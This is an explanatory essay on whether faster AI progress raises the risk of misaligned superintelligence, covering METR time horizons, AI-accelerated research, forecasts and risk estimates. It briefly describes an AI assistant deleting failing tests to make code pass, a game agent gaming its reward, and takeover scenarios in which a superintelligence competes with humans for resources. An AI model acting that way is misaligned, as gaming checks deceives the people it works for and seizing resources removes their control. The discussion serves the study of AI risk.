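# Whether faster AI development raises the risk of misaligned superintelligence

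## What does it mean to say that faster AI progress raises the risk?

AI safety researchers, who study how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, disagree about whether the pace of AI development is itself dangerous. Many believe work that makes AI more powerful, and publicity that draws money and people into that work, bring dangerous systems closer before anyone knows how to make them safe. Critics reply that such systems are a long way off, that speed can reduce some dangers, or that the benefits justify the risk. The dispute is more than twenty years old, and since 2023 it has also been public, with campaigns asking developers to slow down or stop.

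### The terms

Capability means what an AI system can do, whatever goals it pursues. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, wrote grammatical text that made little sense. GPT-4, from 2023, could answer hard questions about law, science and programming. Much of the difference came from compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that training GPT-4 took between 100,000 and a million times as much "effective" compute as training GPT-2. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

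Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant to make a program pass its tests. An aligned assistant would fix the program, while a misaligned one might delete the failing tests, even if it is just as skilled at programming. Some writers use the word more broadly, as when the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in 2014 of intelligence "provably aligned with human values" (quoted in Michael Nielsen, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, 2024). The narrower meaning is easier to apply, but under it an AI that faithfully serves malicious developers counts as aligned.

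A superintelligence is an AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. A misaligned superintelligence is one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), gives a simple example in which someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem and it converts the whole solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. The machine has no malice and reasons correctly, but its makers gave it a goal that left out everything else they cared about.

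Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces stronger AI. A model writes and tests the code that trains its successor, the successor does the same job better and faster, and so on. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion", in a passage that opens Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. Estimates of how strong the loop would be depend on judgment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), uses a scenario based on the views of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, research with the same compute goes ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start. The period runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

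### Three things called acceleration

Acceleration is anything that makes a given level of capability arrive earlier than it otherwise would. People use the word for three different changes, and arguments about speed often go wrong because the two sides mean different ones. In the first, every milestone arrives earlier by the same amount. In the second, progress continues at its expected pace for years and then speeds up near the end, when AI takes over the research. In the third, capability work speeds up but safety work does not.

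A timeline with invented dates shows why this matters. Month 0 is today. On the original schedule, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, the AI Futures Project's estimate for development at full speed.

| | Software engineering automated | AI beats top experts | Safety methods ready | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | month 36 | month 54 | month 50 | 4 months to spare |
| Every milestone a year earlier | month 24 | month 42 | month 50 | 8 months short |
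| Steeper progress near the end | month 36 | month 42 | month 50 | 8 months short |
| Every milestone a year earlier, safety research included | month 24 | month 42 | month 38 | 4 months to spare |

Moving every milestone earlier and steepening the end both bring the final system in month 42. Moving every milestone costs researchers a year of work on weak models but leaves the full 18 months of takeoff, while steepening the end preserves that year but leaves only six months with the models that most resemble the dangerous ones. If researchers learn the most from those late models, as many in the field believe, the steep end is worse than the table suggests, because safety methods would not be ready by month 50. Governments that wait for a striking event before they act would also have six months to respond instead of 18. However, a short takeoff also means fewer months in which a powerful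 and poorly understood system is running and could do harm.

In the bottom row, capabilities arrive on the same dates as in the row where every milestone comes a year early, but the result is the opposite. The risk therefore depends less on when capabilities arrive than on how far safety work has progressed by then, so the relative speed of the two kinds of work deserves its own category.

Real events usually combine several kinds of change. Faster chips, for example, can bring the whole schedule forward, speed up its final stage and weaken safety. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's later book, better hardware makes machine intelligence arrive sooner, leaves more spare computing power for a sudden intelligence explosion once the right software exists, and lets developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they have built.

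### The argument and the people who reject it

The claim that faster progress raises the risk rests on four premises:

1. Work on capabilities brings superintelligence closer.
2. Making superintelligence safe takes time, and that time does not shrink in proportion when capability work speeds up.
3. A system that arrives before its developers are ready is more likely to be misaligned.
4. Misalignment in a superintelligence could be catastrophic.

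Almost by definition, capability work brings superintelligence closer if superintelligence is possible and present methods lead toward it. Sceptics dispute those conditions. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) reports that some doubt language models can ever become superintelligent, while others think superintelligence is many decades away. Others doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but they rank the philosopher David Thorstad's case against it among the strongest available. If language models are a dead end, designing a better one doesn't in itself bring superintelligence closer, but its success still might, by attracting investment and increasing the supply of chips.

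The argument depends mostly on the premise about time. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend it with a thought experiment in which the technology of the century after 1925 arrives in ten years. People do not think ten times faster because their machines improve; if they and their institutions had sped up as well, history would have run the same course in less time. In the thought experiment, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that AI advisers might help a good deal, and they do not claim that the faster decade would be worse overall.

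The opponents say that safety research is speeding up too. Gan reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks researchers who work with current models learn much more about safety in a month than they could have a few years earlier. Some people infer from such arguments that the useful safety work will happen late in any case, so delaying now would achieve little. Amodei concludes nearly the opposite, that developers should slow down and spend a year or two on safety while the research is so productive. Both inferences depend on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which Gan points out nobody has measured.

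One reason unreadiness would lead to misalignment in particular is that anyone who can build a superintelligence can build a harmful one, but building a safe one also requires solving alignment. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares this to fusion: engineers built the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, but seventy years later there was still no fusion power station. A second reason is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence does not determine its final goals, so good goals will not simply appear as capability grows. Many people who dismiss the whole worry do so at this point, because they find the idea of a rogue machine implausible. Better models do tend to understand instructions better, which is some evidence for their view, but a model can understand an instruction without pursuing it, and the assistant that deletes the failing tests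 may know perfectly well what the programmer wanted.

The usual argument for catastrophe is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a superintelligence with the wrong goal would compete with humanity for them and probably win. Nielsen thinks the best reply is that societies have always let innovation proceed and dealt with problems as they appeared, as they did with the ozone hole through the Montreal Protocol. But he answers that this works only if AI improves slowly enough for institutions to adapt. The reply is therefore strongest when progress is slow, and doesn't support the case for speed. Nielsen also thinks the focus on rogue machines misses the larger danger. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could design a lethal virus for a doomsday cult, and faster progress would make this possible sooner, however well alignment went.

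Other opponents can accept all four premises and still oppose slowing down. They argue that even if speed adds to this risk, less speed isn't necessarily better. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, collects several of their reasons in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). If careful developers hold back, reckless ones may determine the outcome. Advanced AI might protect humanity from other disasters, and people alive today might miss its benefits if it is delayed.

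We can roughly calculate whether delay lowers the total risk once other disasters are counted. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* starts from a 50% chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. If each year of alignment research lowers that figure by one percentage point, delay reduces the total risk as long as a year without superintelligence adds less than one point of risk from other sources. Nuclear war adds far less than that, at about one chance in a thousand per century. Only new technologies such as engineered pathogens might add enough. The inputs are guesses, but the comparison is the right one, because anyone who favors speed for the sake of safety has to show that a year of delay adds more risk from other sources than alignment research removes. Effective accelerationists,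 who want technology to advance as fast as possible, go much further. One of their leading figures, who writes as Beff Jezos, calls deceleration the greatest existential risk, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*.

### From differential development to the pause letter

The case for slowing AI grew out of differential technological development, an idea Bostrom first used to argue for hurrying superintelligence. In the 2002 paper, he argued that a ban on a profitable technology will probably fail, but that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. He thought they should delay dangerous technologies and hurry protective ones, so that vaccines, for example, come before new biological weapons. He offered this as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole, as the EA Forum's *Differential progress* explains. He included superintelligence among the technologies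 to hurry because he reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help against other threats, above all self-replicating nanotechnology.

Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective, and takes this change of opinion as a warning about the concept. It is often hard to tell whether a technology is protective or dangerous. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that feels safe behind one may be more willing to strike first. Similarly, a method that makes an AI model easier to control can also make it more useful and profitable.

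In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened the idea to differential intellectual progress. They argued that insights that lower risk, in philosophy as well as engineering, should come before insights that raise it, and so AI safety should advance ahead of AI capability. The worry behind this, as Brian Tomasik put it in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, is that fast development can create extremely powerful tools before society has worked out how to use them well.

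Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) was much more cautious than the 2002 paper. In it, Bostrom treated catastrophe as a plausible default result of an intelligence explosion and considered faster hardware probably bad. He also gave an argument on the other side, which Gregor Betz reconstructs in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017). According to this argument, society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that begins early will take longer because it starts from more primitive technology, which gives society more time to prepare. This supports starting early, but not hurrying once the effort has begun.

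For years afterwards, people who feared AI mostly tried to solve alignment and to avoid speeding up AI themselves. In a December 2022 essay, Grace asked why so few considered actively slowing it down. By this Grace meant less AI progress in general, a shift of effort away from the riskiest work, or a halt to some kinds of research until there is strong confidence in their safety. To the objection that nobody can hold back a valuable technology, Grace answered with a list of cases where people had done so, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy. The list also shows that restraint can be a mistake, since American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year.

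The question reached the newspapers three months later with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. It proposed that developers and outside experts use the pause to write shared safety rules. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed within a week, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the chief executive of the AI developer Stability AI. The number of signatories later passed 31,000. The big laboratories went on training larger models, and new calls to slow down followed in 2025 and 2026.

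As of December 2026, no AI is a superintelligence in the sense defined above, but the loop that Good described has begun. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Toby Ord, 2026) describes how AI systems write code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. Leading companies talk of handing over more and more of the work of building each successor. A few researchers maintain that AI can already match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks.

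## How soon could dangerous systems arrive?

Losing a year of preparation matters more if superintelligence is five years away than if it is thirty, so arguments about the speed of AI development often become arguments about when superintelligence will arrive. Sceptics hold several different views, not all of them about timing. Some think superintelligence is possible but decades away. Some think language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will never lead to it, even if other methods do. Others doubt that even a very powerful AI would threaten humanity's survival. A person can hold any one of these views without the others, and evidence against one may not weaken the rest.

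### The sceptics' case

Much of the case against language models as a route to human-level AI comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he and the computer scientist Jacob Browning argued that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, however long it trained. They thought a machine had to learn about the world by dealing with it directly. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) cites their argument along with a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. The survey report listed weaknesses in long-term planning, memory and the ability to keep learning.

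This argument fits the models of 2026 less well than earlier ones, because developers no longer rely on text alone. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to success. That gives the model some of the practice LeCun wanted, though mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check. Developers also adopt better methods as they find them, so a judgment about scaling up the methods of early 2025 doesn't cover the methods that came after.

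Brookings's own case for reassurance depends almost entirely on superintelligence being far off. It pointed out that exponential growth always stops eventually, that larger training runs had begun to bring smaller gains, and that newer "reasoning" models had improved mostly in science, mathematics, logic and coding. It saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician, and concluded that there was "plenty of time" to solve alignment. But it also said that building superintelligence before there was progress on alignment would be extremely risky.

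*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes inventing a method from using it in products and from people adopting those products. Adoption is slow because people have to retrain, organizations have to change how they work, and regulators demand proof of safety where lives are at stake. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign them around it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restate their thesis that AI does good and harm when people deploy it, which gives people many chances to intervene. Even an AI that improves itself would face external limits, such as laws and restricted access, that it could not remove by redesigning its own software. They therefore argue that people should worry less about how fast capabilities grow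 and more about deployment.

Fast progress on benchmarks does not refute the argument that slow adoption will limit the danger from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold this view, warned that readers who came to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood the argument. It is weakest when applied to AI companies' use of their own models. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new system, but a developer can use a model to help build its successor before anyone outside the company has seen it. If the danger can arise there, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection.

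Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS in September 2026 that there was "a 0% chance" of 2030 being the end of the world (Hong, 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*). This widely quoted claim covers only about four years and leaves open what a superintelligence might do in 2040. Huang also called concerns about AI safety legitimate, and treated safety as an engineering problem for companies to solve. That is a reason to expect a low risk, but hardly zero risk. Nvidia profits from a rapid build-up of AI, and Huang suspects that the people giving warnings have motives of their own, but a motive doesn't show that either side's claims are false.

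Others reject the danger altogether. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill others, though that danger is not obviously smaller. The philosopher Shannon Vallor holds that general intelligence requires sentience, and that language models have no mechanism for it. She may be right about minds, but a machine could design a weapon or break into a bank without feeling anything. Brookings argues that AI systems are tools with no purposes except those people give them, but its own example makes this only partly reassuring. When researchers rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing game, it went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

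### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of how fast AI capabilities are growing come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the calculation works. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours is

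p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The horizon measures difficulty and not how long the AI works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does a model with a two-hour horizon pass every two-hour task half the time. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

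In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time were shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new set because its older tasks did not give reliable figures above 16 hours.

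Getting from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes a little over six doublings. If the trend continues at 3.6 months per doubling, models would get there in the autumn of 2028. At the older pace of seven months, they would get there in the middle of 2030. Nobody knows whether either pace will hold, but the two dates are less than two years apart, a small gap compared with the decades that many sceptics expect it to take.

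The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long humans need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Doublings at different task lengths are also hard to compare. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive than it looked, but it matters less for the growth of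 2026, because difficulty rises steadily with length for tasks longer than half an hour.

### What the measure leaves out

METR measures time horizons with self-contained tasks that have a clear test of success, and most jobs are messier. METR compares its human testers to new hires, who know far less about a project than the people already working on it, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do three days of an experienced employee's work. METR has also found that AIs perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the tasks as unrealistic for similar reasons.

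The time-horizon tasks involve no physical work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. AI that writes excellent software may still be unable to repair a machine. That limitation would delay dangerous systems only a little if they come from software research, which happens inside data centers, but more if they require additional chips, which still take factories and people to make.

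Judgment is a more serious gap, because research depends on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes the results of METR's November update, which included tasks that require judgment. Models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer immediately, which isn't possible for the choice of a new research direction. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Still, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

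### How much AI speeds up AI research

Brookings's remark about technicians was out of date within fourteen months. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that OpenAI's agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers did. But people still chose the research priorities and judged the results, and OpenAI expected bottlenecks elsewhere to keep overall progress from rising as fast as the amount of work.

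OpenAI's figures from November show that AI agents help more with some research tasks than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference, the process of running a finished model.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks data on what agents do inside AI companies undermine the forecasts built on time horizons. Naam compared such data from OpenAI and Google with what benchmark scores imply for the same models. At 80% reliability, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. By Naam's estimate, OpenAI's real horizon at that reliability was around 12 minutes, and from June to October it grew far more slowly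 than forecast.

This is the best recent evidence for a longer wait, but the comparison has weaknesses. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general capability index rather than from direct measurements. Some of the work researchers give to agents may be impossible, whereas human testers have completed most of METR's tasks. People also give better agents harder jobs, so the success rate can stay flat while ability rises. Even so, a thirtyfold gap is too large to ignore, and reading the 27-hour figure as three days of dependable research work overestimates current models.

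The date of superintelligence depends most on whether AI assistance makes better models arrive faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's attempt to find out at Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data on performance, compute and staffing and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in compute did not explain the speedup, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

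The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust. Anthropic had reported in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the private version of that report put the factor just below two and called a higher figure plausible.

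An intelligence explosion requires each round of better models to raise the pace of progress again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of new discoveries. If AI doubled the pace once but never raised it again, progress would continue at the higher speed. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this to mean that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. That extrapolation assumes the models' weakness in judgment will disappear in that time, which nobody has shown. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own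 early-warning threshold.

### How forecasters have done

Expert opinion is a poor guide to arrival dates if experts keep missing in the same direction. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and concludes that nearly everyone expected too little progress. Superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months took six to 18.

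Todd's forecasts were bolder than most, but they were often too low also. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. The largest miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. These are seven famous mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar reward, and OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

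This record weakens any argument that superintelligence must be far away because most experts think so. It also counts against the survey Brookings relied on, since both polls drew on much the same profession at about the same time. However, the misses are not independent, because many share a cause. Reinforcement learning worked better than people expected on problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that other abilities may not have accelerated as much. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, which matters to Narayanan and Kapoor.

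Forecasts of fast progress are not always too slow. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this much too conservative, because METR had already measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR's figure was 27 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks, but the January forecast now looks quite good.

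### Estimates of catastrophe

Published estimates of the risk run from zero to near certainty. Much of the spread comes from disagreement, but some comes from people estimating different things. Paul Christiano, who helped to pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, spoke in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. That statement gives no numerical probability, and a takeover need not kill everyone. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay published by TIME in October, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome, but he does not predict that the deaths would come within that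 time.

Irving does not claim the figure is precise, and uses it to convey that the most basic disputes about AI remain unsettled. Franzen reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has given different figures at different times. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as calling 10% within 20 years a reasonable number to give governments, and as saying in April 2024 that the existential threat was above 50%. The essay gives the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Someone could accept that and still think the overall risk is low because they expect that nobody will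 build superintelligence soon.

Surveys reach beyond the best-known voices, but their results are sensitive to wording. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. A different group of respondents was asked about the same outcome resulting from a human failure to control AI, and their median was 10%. The second scenario is one case of the first, so it cannot be more likely, and the higher median shows that these estimates are not firm.

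None of these figures comes from a tested model, and they are not independent, since the people who give them read one another. People who think AI may kill everyone are also more likely to go into AI safety, and people who sell chips are more likely to think it won't. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who came to the question undecided, treats the uncertainty as a reason to study the question. He notes that lowering the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save more than eight million lives on average. The estimates can't establish how large the risk is, but they show that informed people, including some who build these systems, do not regard it as negligible.

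### Would speed still matter if danger were decades away?

Even if the sceptics are right and superintelligence is thirty years away, a breakthrough that brings every milestone forward by a year leaves alignment researchers and lawmakers with a year less to prepare. Losing that year matters less than it would if superintelligence were close, but it could still matter, because nobody knows how long the preparation will take.

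If dangerous systems are far off, speeding up AI development by a year may add much less risk, because the year of safety research lost is an early one, when nobody knows what the dangerous system will look like. Suppose, for illustration, that research loses half its value for every five years it comes before that system. A year of research done ten years ahead would then be worth a quarter as much as a year done just before the system arrives.

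| Years until superintelligence | Share of preparation time lost if it comes a year sooner | Value of the lost research, compared with a year's work just before arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | about 1/2 |
| 10 | 10% | about 1/4 |
| 30 | 3% | about 1/64 |

The five-year halving is invented, and it undervalues some kinds of work. People still use Bostrom's arguments about goals and intelligence, which predate modern language models by years, and training a generation of researchers or negotiating a treaty takes a long time. But the general pattern is plausible. A distant danger also leaves more time to correct course. If progress in 2030 turns out to be too fast, governments can fund more safety research or slow development in 2035. If the danger were only five years away, they might have to act before they were sure anything was wrong.

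However, this reasoning holds only for a one-time speed-up. If the pace of progress doubles and stays doubled, thirty years become fifteen, and the loss is fifteen years instead of one. METR's estimate for Anthropic is of a change in pace. So anyone who expects a long wait has to say what pace of progress they are assuming, and can't cite the long wait as evidence that acceleration is harmless without first showing that acceleration won't shorten it much.

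Uncertainty about the date is also a reason for concern about acceleration. Someone might put an 80% chance on dangerous systems arriving in thirty years and a 20% chance on five. Using the values in the table, the expected loss from a one-year speed-up is then 0.8 × 1/64 + 0.2 × 1/2, or about 0.11 of a year of late research. Almost nine-tenths of that loss comes from the five-year case, even though this person considers it unlikely. A person would have to be very confident that the danger is far away to treat acceleration as nearly harmless on grounds of time, and the record of the past 18 months gives little support for such confidence.

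Another sceptical view is that a superintelligence would pose no danger. If that is right, faster development does not add to this risk, whenever superintelligence arrives, and no time horizon could disprove it. If instead language models are merely the wrong method, faster progress on them may still help people find the right one, because agents that write code and run experiments can test LeCun's ideas as readily as anyone else's. It is unclear how much they would help, because finding a new method starts with choosing a good research direction, and current models are still weak at that kind of judgment.

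## Can safety research keep up when capabilities speed up?

Acceleration would matter much less if safety research always sped up along with capability research. Whether safety research keeps pace depends largely on the kind of work alignment requires, because more people and computers make some research much faster but hardly help with the rest.

### Research that has to happen in order

Testing how a chatbot responds to 10,000 different requests is parallel work, because a hundred people can divide the requests and finish in about a hundredth of the time. In serial work, each step depends on earlier ones. A researcher may need a new concept before she can state a problem properly, and a hundred colleagues who also lack that concept are little help to her. She may then need to solve that problem before she can see the next one.

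Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have argued since 2013 that alignment needs more serial work than capability research does. They think developers can build a powerful system by combining many separately invented parts with a lot of computing power, but that aligning one requires theory in which each insight builds on the last. If so, anything that brings AI closer, including ordinary economic growth, leaves less time for alignment research, which needs the time more. They concluded in 2013 that slower growth might be good news, though they didn't recommend deliberately slowing the economy.

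An illustration from 2022 uses invented numbers to show how a discovery that helps alignment research can still leave it too little time. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. 180 people could do 900 of those in five years by working in parallel. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, which extra people can't shorten. If superintelligence is 26 years away, all four chains can finish in time. A discovery that brings it two years closer would then be fatal, even if it also completed all the parallel work immediately, because the chains would still need one more year. The illustration was a reply to AI researchers who defended their capability work by saying that it helped alignment more than it helped capabilities.

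Those researchers answer that once dangerous AI is visibly close, talented people and a great deal of money will move into alignment, and a few late years might achieve more than decades of earlier work. But adding people doesn't add time for work that has to be done in sequence. If a field has to rethink its basic concepts three times before it can solve its problem, five years may be too short however many people join. The institute's researchers also say that alignment researchers rarely combine their efforts well. A talented newcomer tends to start a new line of work, so a team four times as large doesn't finish in a quarter of the time.

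A simple formula shows what follows. If a problem needs S years of serial work and P person-years of parallel work, N researchers take roughly

T = S + P/N

years to solve it. Hiring more of them shrinks only the second term. The table uses invented figures in which capability research needs 2 serial years and 800 parallel person-years, while safety research needs 8 and 200.

| | Capability research finishes after | Safety research finishes after | Safety is late by |
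|---|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers in each field | 10 years | 10 years | 0 years |
| 1,000 researchers in each field | 2.8 years | 8.2 years | 5.4 years |
| 1,000 in each, and serial steps four times as fast in both | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 0.9 years |
| 1,000 in each, and serial steps four times as fast in capability research but only twice as fast in safety research | 1.3 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |

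Giving safety and capabilities ten times as many researchers each puts safety more than five years behind. Most of that delay disappears if the steps that must happen in sequence also go faster. AI would therefore leave safety further behind capabilities if it only supplied a huge number of artificial researchers, but it might do little harm if it also shortened each step.

The most doubtful assumption here is that capability research needs so little serial work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. AI research has similar limits. Training runs include computations that must wait for earlier ones, and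 a million artificial researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work and can combine their results. If developers are slow to find better ways of dividing up the work, automated research might speed up progress without causing an intelligence explosion. If capability research in the table also needed eight serial years, it would lose its whole advantage. With 1,000 researchers in each field, it would finish after 8.8 years, slightly later than safety research.

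Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied how far AI research can be split up in this way. The 25-year chains in the alignment illustration are also a guess. So the claim that safety research is more serial than capabilities research is plausible, because safety research has more unsettled concepts, but it rests on intuition about what alignment will involve.

Serial time also differs from calendar time, because people with better tools get through more steps in a year. One reply to the 2013 argument was that economic growth therefore helps serial research, since it lets the same person do more work in a lifetime. The reply is much stronger when applied to AI. A model that reasoned fifty times as fast as a person could finish a chain of steps that would take a person 25 years in six months, provided it could take each step. In September 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, which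 suggests that machines can now shorten some very long chains of human thought.

However, nobody can check a new concept of what an AI "wants" for correctness the way mathematicians can check a proof. METR found that models are also still poor at designing new tests of AI, which is close to everyday safety research.

### What would researchers do with the time?

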